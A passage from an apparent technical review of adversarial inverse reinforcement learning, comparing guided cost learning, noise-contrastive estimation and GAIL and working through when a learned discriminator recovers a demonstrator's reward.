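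The estimate from policy samples alone is unbiased, but its weights reached 600 in the earlier example. Mixing in the demonstrations limits the weights but introduces a bias. Finn and colleagues contrast their method with an energy-based model by Kim and Bengio, whose estimate of the partition function is correct only when the generator samples correctly from the model. Their own estimate is exact in that case and also when the model fits the data.

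Errors in Z can shift the location of the likelihood's maximum, as Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022) point out in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*.

### When the policy matches the current model

If q = p_θ, the best Z is exact, so m = p_θ and the factor q/(q + m) is ½ for every trajectory. The discriminator's gradient becomes

½ ∫ (p − p_θ) ∇c_θ dτ

This is half the likelihood gradient, so doubling the learning rate makes up the difference. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, proved this result for normalised models two years before the equivalence paper. In his version, self-contrastive estimation, the generator is a copy of the model, updated after every step. The copy must stay fixed during differentiation, because if it changed along with θ, D would be ½ for every θ and the gradient would be zero.

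The loss is 2 log 2 at the start of every step, however good the model is, because the classifier compares two identical distributions. A flat discriminator loss therefore doesn't show that learning has stopped.

In GAN-GCL, the policy step moves training towards this situation. In a deterministic environment without discounting, training the policy to its optimum after every cost update would achieve it exactly, and the discriminator's updates would then be ordinary gradient steps on the likelihood. But this would require solving the full control problem after every update, which guided cost learning avoids.

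Goodfellow also found that no discriminator makes a GAN's generator follow the likelihood gradient under the standard game. To follow it, the generator would have to minimise the average of −p(x)/q(x) over its own samples. An untrained generator almost never produces a sample for which that ratio is large, so a few rare samples would dominate the estimate. GAN-GCL avoids this problem by fitting the likelihood in the discriminator instead.

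### When the gradients disagree

Suppose A contains one left turn, B three and C none, and the cost is θ times the number of left turns. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three trajectories have the same cost. The demonstrator makes 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 3 = 1.5 left turns on average, and the model predicts 1.33. The likelihood gradient is the difference, 0.167. It is positive, so a step down the gradient lowers θ, the cost of each left turn.

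| Method | Policy | Policy samples per demonstration | Best Z | Gradient for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | – | – | 3 | 0.167 |
| Discriminator | Uniform | 1 | 3 | 0.083 |
| Discriminator | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1 | 2.49 | −0.041 |
| Discriminator | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 10 | 2.85 | 0.092 |

Against the uniform policy, the discriminator's gradient is half the likelihood gradient, as derived above. Against the non-uniform policy, it has the opposite sign to the likelihood gradient, so training raises the cost of left turns even though the demonstrator makes more of them than the model predicts. The factor q/(q + m) is about 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.20 for C. The model's largest error is that it assigns far too much probability to C, the route without left turns. The policy seldom takes C, so the discriminator gives this error little weight. Guided cost learning with the same three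 choices has an identical gradient, so it would also raise the cost of left turns.

The last row shows a remedy. With M policy samples for each demonstration, the factor becomes Mq/(Mq + m). As M grows, this factor approaches one and the gradient approaches the likelihood gradient. Yu, Zhang and colleagues achieve this by giving the generated samples M times the weight in the loss, which adds little computation. In their analysis, the squared error due to a finite M shrinks as 1/M², but the sampling variance can grow as M²/n for n samples. The best M is therefore finite, and they expect it to be at most one to ten times the square root of n.

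### Learning from a fixed generator

Training can reach the correct optimum even if an individual step goes in the wrong direction. While the generator stays fixed, the discriminator minimises a fixed loss, whose minimum is described by the theory of noise-contrastive estimation. Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced this method in *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010). In a longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), they proved that with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the classification objective has a single optimum, the data density. The only condition on the noise is that its density is nonzero wherever the data density is nonzero.

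The model is normalised at the optimum, although nothing in the method forces it to add up to one. Maximum likelihood could not treat Z as a free parameter in this way, because making Z smaller would raise the likelihood without limit. In the classifier, a Z that is too small makes generated samples look real, and the loss penalises this.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that, for a model with finitely many parameters, the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the data density exactly, that the data are enough to tell different settings apart, and that the optimiser finds the global optimum. Under these conditions the estimate still converges when the generator is poor, which supports Finn and colleagues' claim that their procedure is consistent even if the generator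 never learns to sample from the data distribution. This also explains why the cost differences in the earlier worked example were correct with either policy.

### Restricted cost functions

The left-turn cost cannot reproduce the demonstrator's probabilities for any θ, because it would have to make A more likely than both B and C, and A's number of left turns lies between theirs. Maximum likelihood still gives a single estimate, θ ≈ −0.10, at which the model's average number of left turns matches the demonstrator's. The discriminator's estimate, even when it is trained to its optimum, depends on the policy. It is θ ≈ −0.13 against the uniform policy and θ ≈ 0.08 against the non-uniform one, and these opposite signs mean that left turns are desirable under one estimate and undesirable under the other.

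Matsuda, Uehara and Hyvärinen (2019), in *Information Criteria for Non-normalized Models*, describe the general reason the two can differ. Maximum likelihood picks the model closest to the data in KL divergence, which involves only the data and the model. Noise-contrastive estimation minimises a different divergence, which also depends on the noise density. Both divergences are zero when a model fits perfectly, but when no model does, they can rank the models differently.

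Training the policy can remove this dependence. Suppose that the policy is flexible enough to match any cost, and that GAN-GCL reaches a point where neither the cost nor the policy changes. The policy step stops only at q = p_θ, where the discriminator's gradient is half the likelihood gradient, so one is zero only when the other is. In the left-turn example, that happens at θ ≈ −0.10. A restricted cost therefore still leads to the maximum-likelihood answer if the policy can match it and training converges. If the cost cannot fit the demonstrations and the policy cannot match the cost, the result generally depends on the policy's limitations, and the claim of consistency fails. This may well be the case for robots with neural-network policies and a few dozen demonstrations.

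### Finite data

All of these results use exact averages over p. With a finite set of demonstrations and a very flexible cost, the discriminator can separate the demonstrations from the policy's samples perfectly. As Gutmann and Hyvärinen note, the objective reaches its bound when the classifier assigns every sample to the right source with complete confidence. The cost then falls without limit on the recorded trajectories and gives little information about similar ones. An unrestricted cost function therefore needs some regularisation, despite the theorem that it recovers the data density.

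When the model family includes the true distribution, the number of generated samples affects the precision of the estimates. Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that if the noise has the same distribution as the data and there are as many noise samples as data points, a normalised model's estimates have twice the variance of maximum likelihood in large samples. With ten noise samples per data point, the ratio falls to 1.1. They recommended noise that resembles the data, but *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) shows that the data distribution is not the best noise distribution for estimating the parameters. Thus a policy that imitates perfectly, which is the goal of imitation learning, does not provide the best samples for learning the cost.

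*Noise contrastive estimation* (Riou-Durand and Chopin, 2018) compares estimation by classification with Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, which maximises the likelihood using a simulated estimate of the normalising constant. The two methods become equivalent as the number of artificial samples grows while the data stay fixed. When both grow in proportion and the artificial samples are independent, the classification estimator always has the smaller variance in the limit. So if the model can fit the data, departing from the likelihood gradient is not necessarily a defect.

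These comparisons assume that the two distributions overlap. Yu, Zhang and colleagues explain that when the KL divergence between the distributions exceeds some tens of nats (units of natural logarithm), a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the density ratio badly. Distributions over long trajectories easily diverge by this much.

### Do the alternating updates converge?

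Training may not reach the equilibrium even when we know where it is. Goodfellow and colleagues' original convergence proof works with probability distributions directly, where the problem is convex. In a 2014 paper, Goodfellow explained why this can fail with neural networks. The generator should reduce its loss against the best discriminator, but each step reduces only its loss against the current one, which is a lower bound on that loss. A step may therefore loosen the bound without reducing the loss against the best discriminator, and the two networks may then oscillate. He suggested that this explained the underfitting seen in early GANs, but had no direct evidence for it. GAN-GCL is further from the original theory because its generator minimises the log-odds loss, which is not the negative of the discriminator's loss.

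The structured discriminator does have an advantage in one idealised case. Merge the cost and bias into one function f, as Fu and colleagues do, so that m = exp f, and let f take a separate value for each trajectory. A small gradient step then changes f(τ) in proportion to

[q(τ)/(q(τ) + m(τ))] (p(τ) − m(τ))

Training raises m(τ) when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high, whatever the current policy. The policy affects only the speed of this correction. Unlike a plain discriminator, f therefore has a fixed target, log p, and approaches it as long as the policy's probabilities do not shrink towards zero. The target that the policy is trained towards settles as f does.

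This guarantee does not hold for a neural network. Its parameters are shared between trajectories, so correcting the value of one trajectory changes the values of others, and the left-turn example shows that the net effect can be to move further from the right answer. When the cost function is restricted, the discriminator's optimum also depends on the policy, and the policy's optimum depends on the cost.

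Removing the alternation gives stronger guarantees. If the policy is at its optimum before every cost update, the method is gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, this function is convex, so small enough steps approach its minimum. Yu, Zhang and colleagues instead keep the generator fixed and prove a bound for exponential families, the class of models that includes such linear costs. If M is large enough, normalised gradient steps come within a distance δ of the true parameters after a number of steps proportional to κ³/δ². Here κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each combination of parameters. The bound does not cover neural networks or a policy that changes during training.

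For discriminators that judge single steps, Gleave and Toyer derive the same half-gradient in deterministic environments, and Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, extend the argument to stochastic ones. Both assume that the function inside the discriminator is the soft advantage of some reward and that the policy is soft-optimal for that reward. Gleave and Toyer point out that nothing guarantees the first assumption during training, so their theorem does not prove convergence, though it may help to explain why the method often works.

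## When is the recovered function the demonstrator's reward?

At the optimum of the structured discriminator, the negative of the learned cost equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's trajectory density, up to a constant. The Boltzmann assumption matters only when we interpret this function as the demonstrator's reward. It does not restrict what the discriminator can fit, because any density p that is positive everywhere is a Boltzmann distribution with energy −log p and Z = 1. If a lottery machine had produced the trajectories, training would recover its log-probabilities equally well, but interpreting them as a reward would wrongly attribute preferences to the machine.

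### What the assumption says about the demonstrator

As a description of the demonstrator's behaviour, the Boltzmann model implies that adding one unit to a trajectory's total reward multiplies its odds against any other trajectory by e. This holds whether the totals are near 3 or near 300, and whatever other trajectories are available. The model also implies that the demonstrator most often takes the trajectory with the highest total reward.

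The recovered function depends on how finely the recordings distinguish trajectories. Suppose a commuter likes two roads equally and takes each half the time, but one road has two lanes and the recordings show which lane the commuter used. If each lane accounts for a quarter of the trips, the fitted cost of driving in either lane is log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than the cost of the other road. A soft-optimal commuter who liked both roads equally would take the two-lane road two thirds of the time, because the entropy term rewards having more options. The actual commuter doesn't care about lanes and gets no such bonus, so the fitted cost makes them appear to dislike the two-lane road.

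Even when the model fits, it does not explain why the demonstrator's choices vary. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, meaning repeated choices that affect later options, instead assume that each action carries a private bonus that changes from moment to moment, and that the agent always picks the best action given these bonuses. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts give identical behaviour if the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale. In that case, behavioural data cannot distinguish them. A robot that maximises the recovered reward without any randomness would correct the demonstrator's mistakes if the first account is right, but would ignore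 some of what the demonstrator wanted if the second is right.

### Scale and randomness

The model so far has fixed the amount of randomness in the agent's choices. A more general soft-optimal agent has a temperature λ and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), so a higher λ makes its choices more random. An agent with rewards of 1 and 0 for two actions and λ = 1 picks the better action 73% of the time, and so does an agent with rewards of 10 and 0 and λ = 10. The second agent's higher temperature cancels out its larger reward, so the two agents' data are identical. Levine notes that one can always absorb the temperature into the reward, so one can infer only the ratio r/λ from behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that λ is known when they analyse which rewards one can infer from behaviour.

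An unknown scale is harmless if a new agent maximises only the recovered reward, because rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The scale matters when an engineer adds another term, such as a penalty for energy use, or compares the rewards of two demonstrators.

A temperature that varies between situations is a worse problem. Suppose a person makes two kinds of decision, and in both the better option is worth 1 more than the other. They choose correctly 88% of the time at work, where they are attentive (λ = 0.5), and 62% of the time at home, where they are distracted (λ = 2). The recovered reward differences are 2 and 0.5, so the person appears to care four times as much about the decisions at work, and no single rescaling of the reward corrects both differences.

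### A demonstrator who never errs

In the limit as λ approaches zero, the agent always takes the best action. If it has one best trajectory, that trajectory has probability one and all others have probability zero, which no finite cost can produce. The discriminator's optimum then gives the demonstrated trajectory a log-probability of 0 and every other trajectory minus infinity. Training a policy on this function would teach it to copy the expert, but the function doesn't rank the alternatives the expert rejected. In practice, regularisation or early stopping keeps the costs finite, so any ranking of the rejected alternatives comes from these choices and the network's architecture.

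Cao and colleagues point out that a deterministic expert reveals only that its actions have the highest value. One could assign any positive reward to the expert's action in each state and zero to the others, and the same behaviour would be optimal. A demonstrator who occasionally errs reveals more, because the frequency of each error indicates how bad it is. But the errors have to occur often enough for their frequency to be estimated. If the better of two actions is worth 10 more, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. From a few dozen demonstrations, one could not distinguish this agent from a deterministic one, or a difference of 10 from a difference of 20.

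### Systematic errors

The Boltzmann model allows for random mistakes, but not for a mistake that the demonstrator makes most of the time, because under the model the most frequent choice has the highest reward. Consider a driver who loses 0.1 units of reward per minute and chooses between a 20-minute route and a 25-minute route. The driver wrongly believes that the first route takes 30 minutes, so takes the second 62% of the time. The discriminator fits this behaviour perfectly, but the recovered function is 0.5 higher for the second route, whereas the driver's real reward is 0.5 higher for the first.

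More demonstrations would only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise. The loss would not reveal the error either, because a driver who knew the travel times and preferred the second route for its scenery would produce the same data. Distinguishing the two explanations requires evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as what the driver believes about travel times.

### What the discriminator recovers from a soft-optimal demonstrator

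From here on, we assume the demonstrator is exactly soft-optimal with λ = 1. Even then, the recovered function equals the total reward only if the environment meets certain conditions.

Let f(τ) = −c_θ(τ) − log Z be the learned part of the discriminator's log-odds. Because the first-state and transition probabilities cancel out of the discriminator, what remains at the optimum is the sum of the demonstrator's own log-probabilities:

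f(τ) = Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

Each term is a soft advantage. With discount factor γ,

log π(a_t | s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + γ E[V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_t)

where the expectation is over the next state, given s_t and a_t. Count the time remaining as part of the state, and set V to zero after the last step. First take γ = 1. The expected value of the next state equals its actual value minus the difference between the two, V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]. Substitute this and add up the steps. The values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

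f(τ) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − V(s_1) − Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})])

The last sum measures the agent's luck. It is positive when the agent's actions led to better states than expected and negative when they led to worse ones. The discriminator subtracts it because an agent's action probabilities cannot depend on outcomes the agent has not yet seen.

In a deterministic environment, every luck term is zero, so f is the total reward minus V(s_1). If every episode also begins in the same state, V(s_1) is a constant, and the discriminator recovers the total reward up to that constant. Writing text word by word is deterministic, since the next state is the old text plus the chosen word. Only the total reward for each trajectory is recovered, and many different per-step rewards can produce the same totals.

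If episodes start in different states, V(s_1) varies and we can no longer use f to compare trajectories with different starts. Demonstrations show which of its available options an agent prefers, but not which set of options it would rather have. Suppose a driver starts some days where the only route has a reward of 10, and other days where the only route has a reward of 0. The driver has no choice on either day, so every action has probability one and f is zero for both trips.

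### What discounting adds

With γ below 1, the values of the intermediate states no longer cancel completely:

f(τ) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − V(s_1) − (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥2} V(s_t) − γ Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})])

The new third term penalises trajectories that pass through valuable states, so f matches neither the undiscounted nor the discounted sum of rewards, even in a deterministic environment.

Suppose that an agent with γ = ½ can either take a reward of 1 now, which ends the episode, or wait and choose at the next step between rewards of 1 and 0. The state after waiting has value log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, so waiting is worth half of that, 0.66. The agent takes the immediate reward in 58% of episodes, waits and takes the 1 in 30%, and waits and takes the 0 in 11%. Taking the 1 now and taking it after waiting have equal undiscounted totals, discounted totals that differ by 0.5, and values of f that differ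 by 0.66. Between the two trajectories that involve waiting, f differs by 1, as if there were no discounting, because the reward is immediate by the time the agent chooses between them.

Gleave and Toyer avoid the extra term by defining a discounted likelihood, which raises the probability of the action taken after t steps to the power γ^t. In a deterministic environment, its logarithm is the discounted total reward minus the value of the starting state. But the discounted likelihood does not sum to one over trajectories, and the demonstrations do not come from it. A discriminator that classifies actual trajectories learns the ordinary likelihood.

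Levine describes discounting as a change to the dynamics, in which each step ends the episode with probability 1 − γ and no reward follows. On that view the extra term, (1 − γ)V(s_{t+1}), is another form of luck. It is the difference between V(s_{t+1}), the value if the episode continues, and the average, γV(s_{t+1}).

### A gamble

For example, an agent might choose between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with a reward of +2 or −2, each equally likely. It receives the reward in the next state, where it has no further choice. The gamble's expected reward is 0, so a soft-optimal agent gambles half the time.

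The most direct way to extend the trajectory model to random dynamics is to multiply the probability of each trajectory's transitions by the exponential of its total reward, then normalise. Levine derives this reward-tilted model from a standard approach to probabilistic inference. In the gamble, the weights are 1 for playing safe, ½e² ≈ 3.69 for a win and ½e⁻² ≈ 0.07 for a loss, which sum to Z ≈ 4.76.

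| Outcome | Total reward | Soft-optimal agent | Reward-tilted model | f from the soft-optimal agent's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 50% | 21% | −0.69 |
| Win | +2 | 25% | 78% | −0.69 |
| Loss | −2 | 25% | 1% | −0.69 |

The reward-tilted model predicts that the agent gambles 79% of the time and wins 98% of its gambles, which no policy can achieve with a fair coin. Levine explains that the model in effect lets the agent influence the dynamics, subject to a penalty, to avoid unlikely but terrible outcomes. The gamble's value is then the logarithm of the average of exp V over the possible next states (1.33) instead of the average of V (0). One very good outcome can dominate the average of exp V. If the dynamics are held fixed and only the policy can change, the ordinary soft values apply and the agent gambles half the time.

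The last column shows the opposite problem, inferring the reward from behaviour. The soft-optimal agent picks each action with probability ½, so the optimal f is log ½ for all three outcomes. For a win, the formula gives 2 − log 2 − 2, where the final 2 is luck. The recovered function gives winning and losing the same value, although the agent's rewards for them differ by 4.

A policy trained on this f still imitates correctly, gambling half the time because f favors neither action. The error shows when the environment changes. If the chance of winning rises to 75%, the gamble is worth 1 on average and the original agent gambles 73% of the time, but a policy trained on f still gambles half the time.

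### Do random dynamics change the analysis?

Finn and colleagues state their trajectory model for deterministic dynamics and deal with random dynamics in a footnote. They write that a more general formula exists but "the analysis largely remains the same", because the state probabilities do not depend on θ and so cancel in all likelihood ratios.

This is correct for the algorithm. If one includes the transition probabilities in both the model and the policy's density, all three parts of the equivalence proof still hold, with causal entropy replacing the full entropy of q, so the two algorithms still make the same updates.

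The footnote leaves the meaning of the cost unclear. If the general formula is the reward-tilted model, it misdescribes a soft-optimal demonstrator, as the gamble shows. If it is the maximum causal entropy model, the transition probabilities factor out and leave the product of the action probabilities, whose logarithm is the total reward only when the transitions are deterministic.

Gleave and Toyer object to the reward-tilted model because it can give a trajectory an arbitrarily high probability if the reward is large enough. If a transition has probability ε, no real policy can produce a trajectory containing it with probability greater than ε. In their example, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a long but certain path, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. With strong enough discounting, the reward-tilted model favours the shortcut,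 although the safe path always has the higher expected return. They conclude that guided cost learning is well founded only for deterministic dynamics.

The mismatch can also make imitation inaccurate when the cost function has a restricted form. In the gamble with a 75% chance of winning, suppose the learned reward is θ times the payoff. The agent's true θ is 1, and it gambles 73% of the time. Fitting the reward-tilted model to its data by maximum likelihood gives θ ≈ 0.14 and a predicted gambling rate of 54%. Under the reward-tilted model, an agent with a large θ would lose far fewer than a quarter of its gambles, so the observed losses lower the estimate of θ.

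GAN-GCL does no better. At the point where neither the discriminator nor the policy would change, θ ≈ 0.11 and the policy gambles 53% of the time. If the cost network could assign any value to each trajectory, the policy could reach the correct 73%, because the network would learn log π instead of the reward. Restricting the network to the true form of the reward would normally help, but here it prevents both imitation and recovery of the reward.

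### Does the model assume a myopic demonstrator?

Cao and colleagues make a different criticism. They compare the reward-tilted formula with the trajectory distribution of a soft-optimal agent and conclude that maximum-entropy IRL implicitly assumes π(a | s) ∝ exp r(s, a). An agent with this policy is myopic, because it considers only immediate reward. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) accordingly write in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* that Finn and colleagues solved a "myopic" version of maximum-entropy IRL. Kang repeats the criticism in a lecture note, but the note's summary limits it to random transitions.

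The gamble can test the claim of myopia. Both actions have an immediate reward of zero, so a myopic agent gambles half the time, whatever the chance of winning. When that chance is 100%, the environment is deterministic.

| Chance of winning | Myopic agent gambles | Soft-optimal agent gambles | Reward-tilted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| 75% | 50% | 73% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 79% |

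When transitions are deterministic, the trajectory model agrees exactly with the soft-optimal agent, which looks ahead to the payoff, so the charge is wrong. The mistake is to match the two formulas step by step. Both are products over the steps of an episode, and two products can be equal without having equal factors. In the trajectory model, the probability of an action given the current state includes the weight of everything that can follow, so it equals exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)). Cao and colleagues accept in their appendix that the trajectory model is consistent with a soft-optimal agent in this case.

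With random dynamics, the model's predictions are wrong. They take later payoffs into account but give too much weight to the good ones, so the way the model chooses actions is better described as optimistic than myopic.

The charge does identify a real problem with the function that the model recovers. Cao and colleagues fit a per-step reward, which may also depend on time, to a soft-optimal agent's trajectories under the reward-tilted model. The best fit is

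r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

up to a constant for each time step. This is the soft advantage, log π(a | s). An agent with this function as its reward gains nothing by looking ahead, because all states then have the same value, so a myopic agent would behave in the same way. Under deterministic dynamics the true reward fits the trajectories equally well, because the value terms cancel along each trajectory. Under random dynamics they leave the luck terms behind, and the true reward fits perfectly only if V does not depend on the state. A perfect fit therefore excludes the true reward in most random environments and selects a function that makes the demonstrator look myopic.

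### What further evidence would reveal the reward?

No method could recover the payoffs of +2 and −2 from the fair gamble alone. The agent has no choice after it wins or loses, so it would behave identically if both payoffs were 0. Yet if the reward is θ times the payoff, the trajectory model's likelihood has a single maximum at θ = 0, which would mean that the agent doesn't care about payoffs. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the likelihood is the same for every θ, which correctly reflects the lack of information.

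Cao and colleagues show that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the gamble, let W and L be the unknown payoffs for winning and losing, relative to playing safe. The agent takes the fair gamble half the time, so ½W + ½L = 0. If it takes the 75% gamble 73% of the time, that gamble is worth log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 more than playing safe, so ¾W + ¼L = 1. Solving the two equations gives W = 2 and L = −2. This calculation relies on the agent having the same reward and the same known temperature in both environments.

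Their numerical experiment used ten states, five actions and randomly generated rewards. Given the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, the fitting procedure reproduced the policy almost perfectly from each of six starting points, but it did not recover the true reward. When they added the optimal policy for the same reward with a discount factor of 0.25, the procedure consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

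Economists more often assume that they already know the reward of one action in every state, which Kang and colleagues call an anchor action. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is specified in advance. The log-probability of the anchor action then gives an equation for V that contains no unknown rewards. Solving it lets one compute the luck in each trajectory and add it back to f, provided that the transition probabilities are also known. This would not help in the gamble, because each state after the gamble offers only one action, and using that action as an anchor would require already knowing the payoff.

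## What is lost when the generator's density is unknown or left out?

The structured discriminator subtracts log q(τ), so it needs a generator with a computable density, which many generators lack. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) leaves the density out even though its policy has one. A discriminator can train a good generator in both cases, but whether it also retains a reward depends largely on how the method handles the generator's entropy.

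### Which generators have a computable density?

A stochastic policy is the easiest case. In each state its network outputs the parameters of a distribution, such as a probability for each action or the mean and variance of a Gaussian, so the log-probability of the chosen action takes one line of code. Autoregressive models, which generate text word by word or images pixel by pixel, multiply conditional probabilities in the same way. An invertible flow turns noise z into a sample x through steps that one can also run backwards. To find the density of x, one recovers z and corrects for how much the steps stretch space:

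log q(x) = log p_z(z) − log |det ∂x/∂z|

Finn and colleagues suggested autoregressive and invertible models as natural candidates for their discriminator.

An ordinary GAN generator also maps noise to samples, but it generally has no inverse, and its noise usually has far fewer dimensions than its output. For example, *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (Kim and Bengio, 2016) turned 100 random numbers into 64 × 64 colour images (12,288 numbers each). Such images lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has no volume in the space of all images, so the density that the structured discriminator needs does not exist. Adding a little noise to each image would create a density, but evaluating it would require integrating over all values of the input noise z.

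Diffusion policies, which are common in robotic manipulation, fall in between. They start from a random action and remove noise from it in many small steps. Many noise paths can lead to the same final action, so its probability is an integral over all of them. One can compute this probability by replacing the random path with a deterministic one and tracking how it stretches space, but this takes a lot of computation and often relies on random estimates. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier approach that rewrites the denoising process as an invertible mapping, and proposes a different parameterisation of the policy that avoids the difficulty.

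### How GAIL matches occupancies

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argued that learning a cost function is indirect if the goal is only to imitate. They worked out which policy results from learning a cost function and then running reinforcement learning on it, and looked for a way to find that policy directly.

Their starting point is maximum causal entropy IRL with a penalty ψ on the cost function. The learned cost maximises

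−ψ(c) + min_π (E_π[c] − H(π)) − E_E[c]

where E_π[c] is the policy's expected discounted total cost, E_E[c] is the expert's, and H(π) is the policy's causal entropy. A good cost is thus low for the expert and high for other policies.

The next step replaces policies with occupancies. Let ρ_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The expected cost is then Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a), a linear function of ρ_π. Dividing ρ_π(s, a) by its sum over actions gives back π(a | s), so each occupancy belongs to exactly one policy. In terms of occupancies, the problem is convex in ρ_π and concave in c, which allows one to swap the maximum and the minimum. The policy therefore minimises

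max_c [Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c)] − H(π)

The first term measures the mismatch between the two occupancies, and ψ determines how.

Without a penalty on the cost function, the cost could grow without limit wherever the policy's occupancy differs from the expert's, so the policy would have to match the expert's occupancy exactly. With a finite set of demonstrations, it would then have to avoid every state and action missing from them. Earlier apprenticeship-learning methods allowed only weighted sums of chosen features as costs. These methods scale to large problems, but they can fail to imitate the expert if no such cost explains the expert's behaviour.

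Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that allows any negative cost and equals the expert's average of −c − log(1 − exp c). Substituting it cancels the expert's linear term and leaves

max_c Σ [ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − exp c)]

Substituting c = log(1 − D) gives E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)], the negative of the plain discriminator's loss. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their D is high for the policy.) The discriminator classifies single state-action pairs, and its optimal output is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Against this optimal discriminator, the policy minimises, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancies minus λH(π), where λ is an adjustable entropy weight.

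The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the discriminator and a policy step that uses log(1 − D) as the cost. For the policy step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

### GAIL's benchmark results

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true cost, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average scores on four tasks with the smallest set of demonstrations. The feature-based column shows the score of the better of two apprenticeship-learning methods.

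| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Feature-based | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | – | −67.2 | −4.1 |

On the larger locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. The exception was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, and behavioural cloning did better there. GAIL needed 25 million simulated state-action pairs for HalfCheetah and Ant and 75 million for Humanoid, which was comparable to what TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true cost. Behavioural cloning needs no simulation. All these scores measure how well the policy performs the original task, not how well the discriminator works as a reward.

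### What remains in GAIL's discriminator?

Once the policy matches the expert, the best plain discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so a new policy could learn nothing from it. Fu and colleagues therefore hold that GAIL does not recover rewards. Finn and colleagues had earlier held that GAIL's policy optimises a cost learned by maximum-entropy IRL, but that this cost "remains implicit within the discriminator and cannot be recovered". They inferred this from their own equivalence, but its proof needs a structured discriminator and the log-odds loss, so it doesn't cover GAIL.

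Ho and Ermon's derivation better supports the first half of this reading. If λ is positive and training reaches equilibrium, the policy is soft-optimal for the cost log(1 − D) at temperature λ. The discriminator must then contain a usable cost, so it cannot be constant unless the policy is uniformly random.

Suppose one state has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a soft-optimal expert picks the better action 73% of the time. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, solving for the equilibrium gives the following values.

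| λ | Policy picks better action | D for better action | D for worse action | Reward difference | Difference divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.512 | 0.470 | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 73% | 0.5001 | 0.4996 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 73% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |

Dividing the difference by λ corrects for the temperature. As λ shrinks, the corrected difference approaches the expert's true value of 1, but the uncorrected difference becomes too small for a real network to represent reliably. A large λ makes the difference easy to detect, but the entropy bonus pulls the policy away from the expert. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, where a value of 0.001 improved the score from −67.2 to −32.4 with four demonstrations. Finn and colleagues are right that a cost can be implicit in GAIL's equilibrium, and Fu and colleagues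 are right about the discriminator that GAIL would normally produce.

GAIL's policy has a density, so the claim that the cost "cannot be recovered" is too strong. After training, one can add log π(a | s) to the discriminator's log-odds. With the optimal discriminator, the sum is the expert's log π_E(a | s) plus the log of the ratio of the expert's visitation frequency at s to the policy's. Once the occupancies match, the sum is log π(a | s), which one can compute from the policy alone.

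Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call log π a trivial estimate of the reward. It fits the behaviour perfectly but differs from the true reward by the value terms in the soft advantage. They also note that occupancies depend on the transition probabilities, so a reward taken from GAIL's discriminator depends on the dynamics of the training environment.

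### An energy function without a generator density

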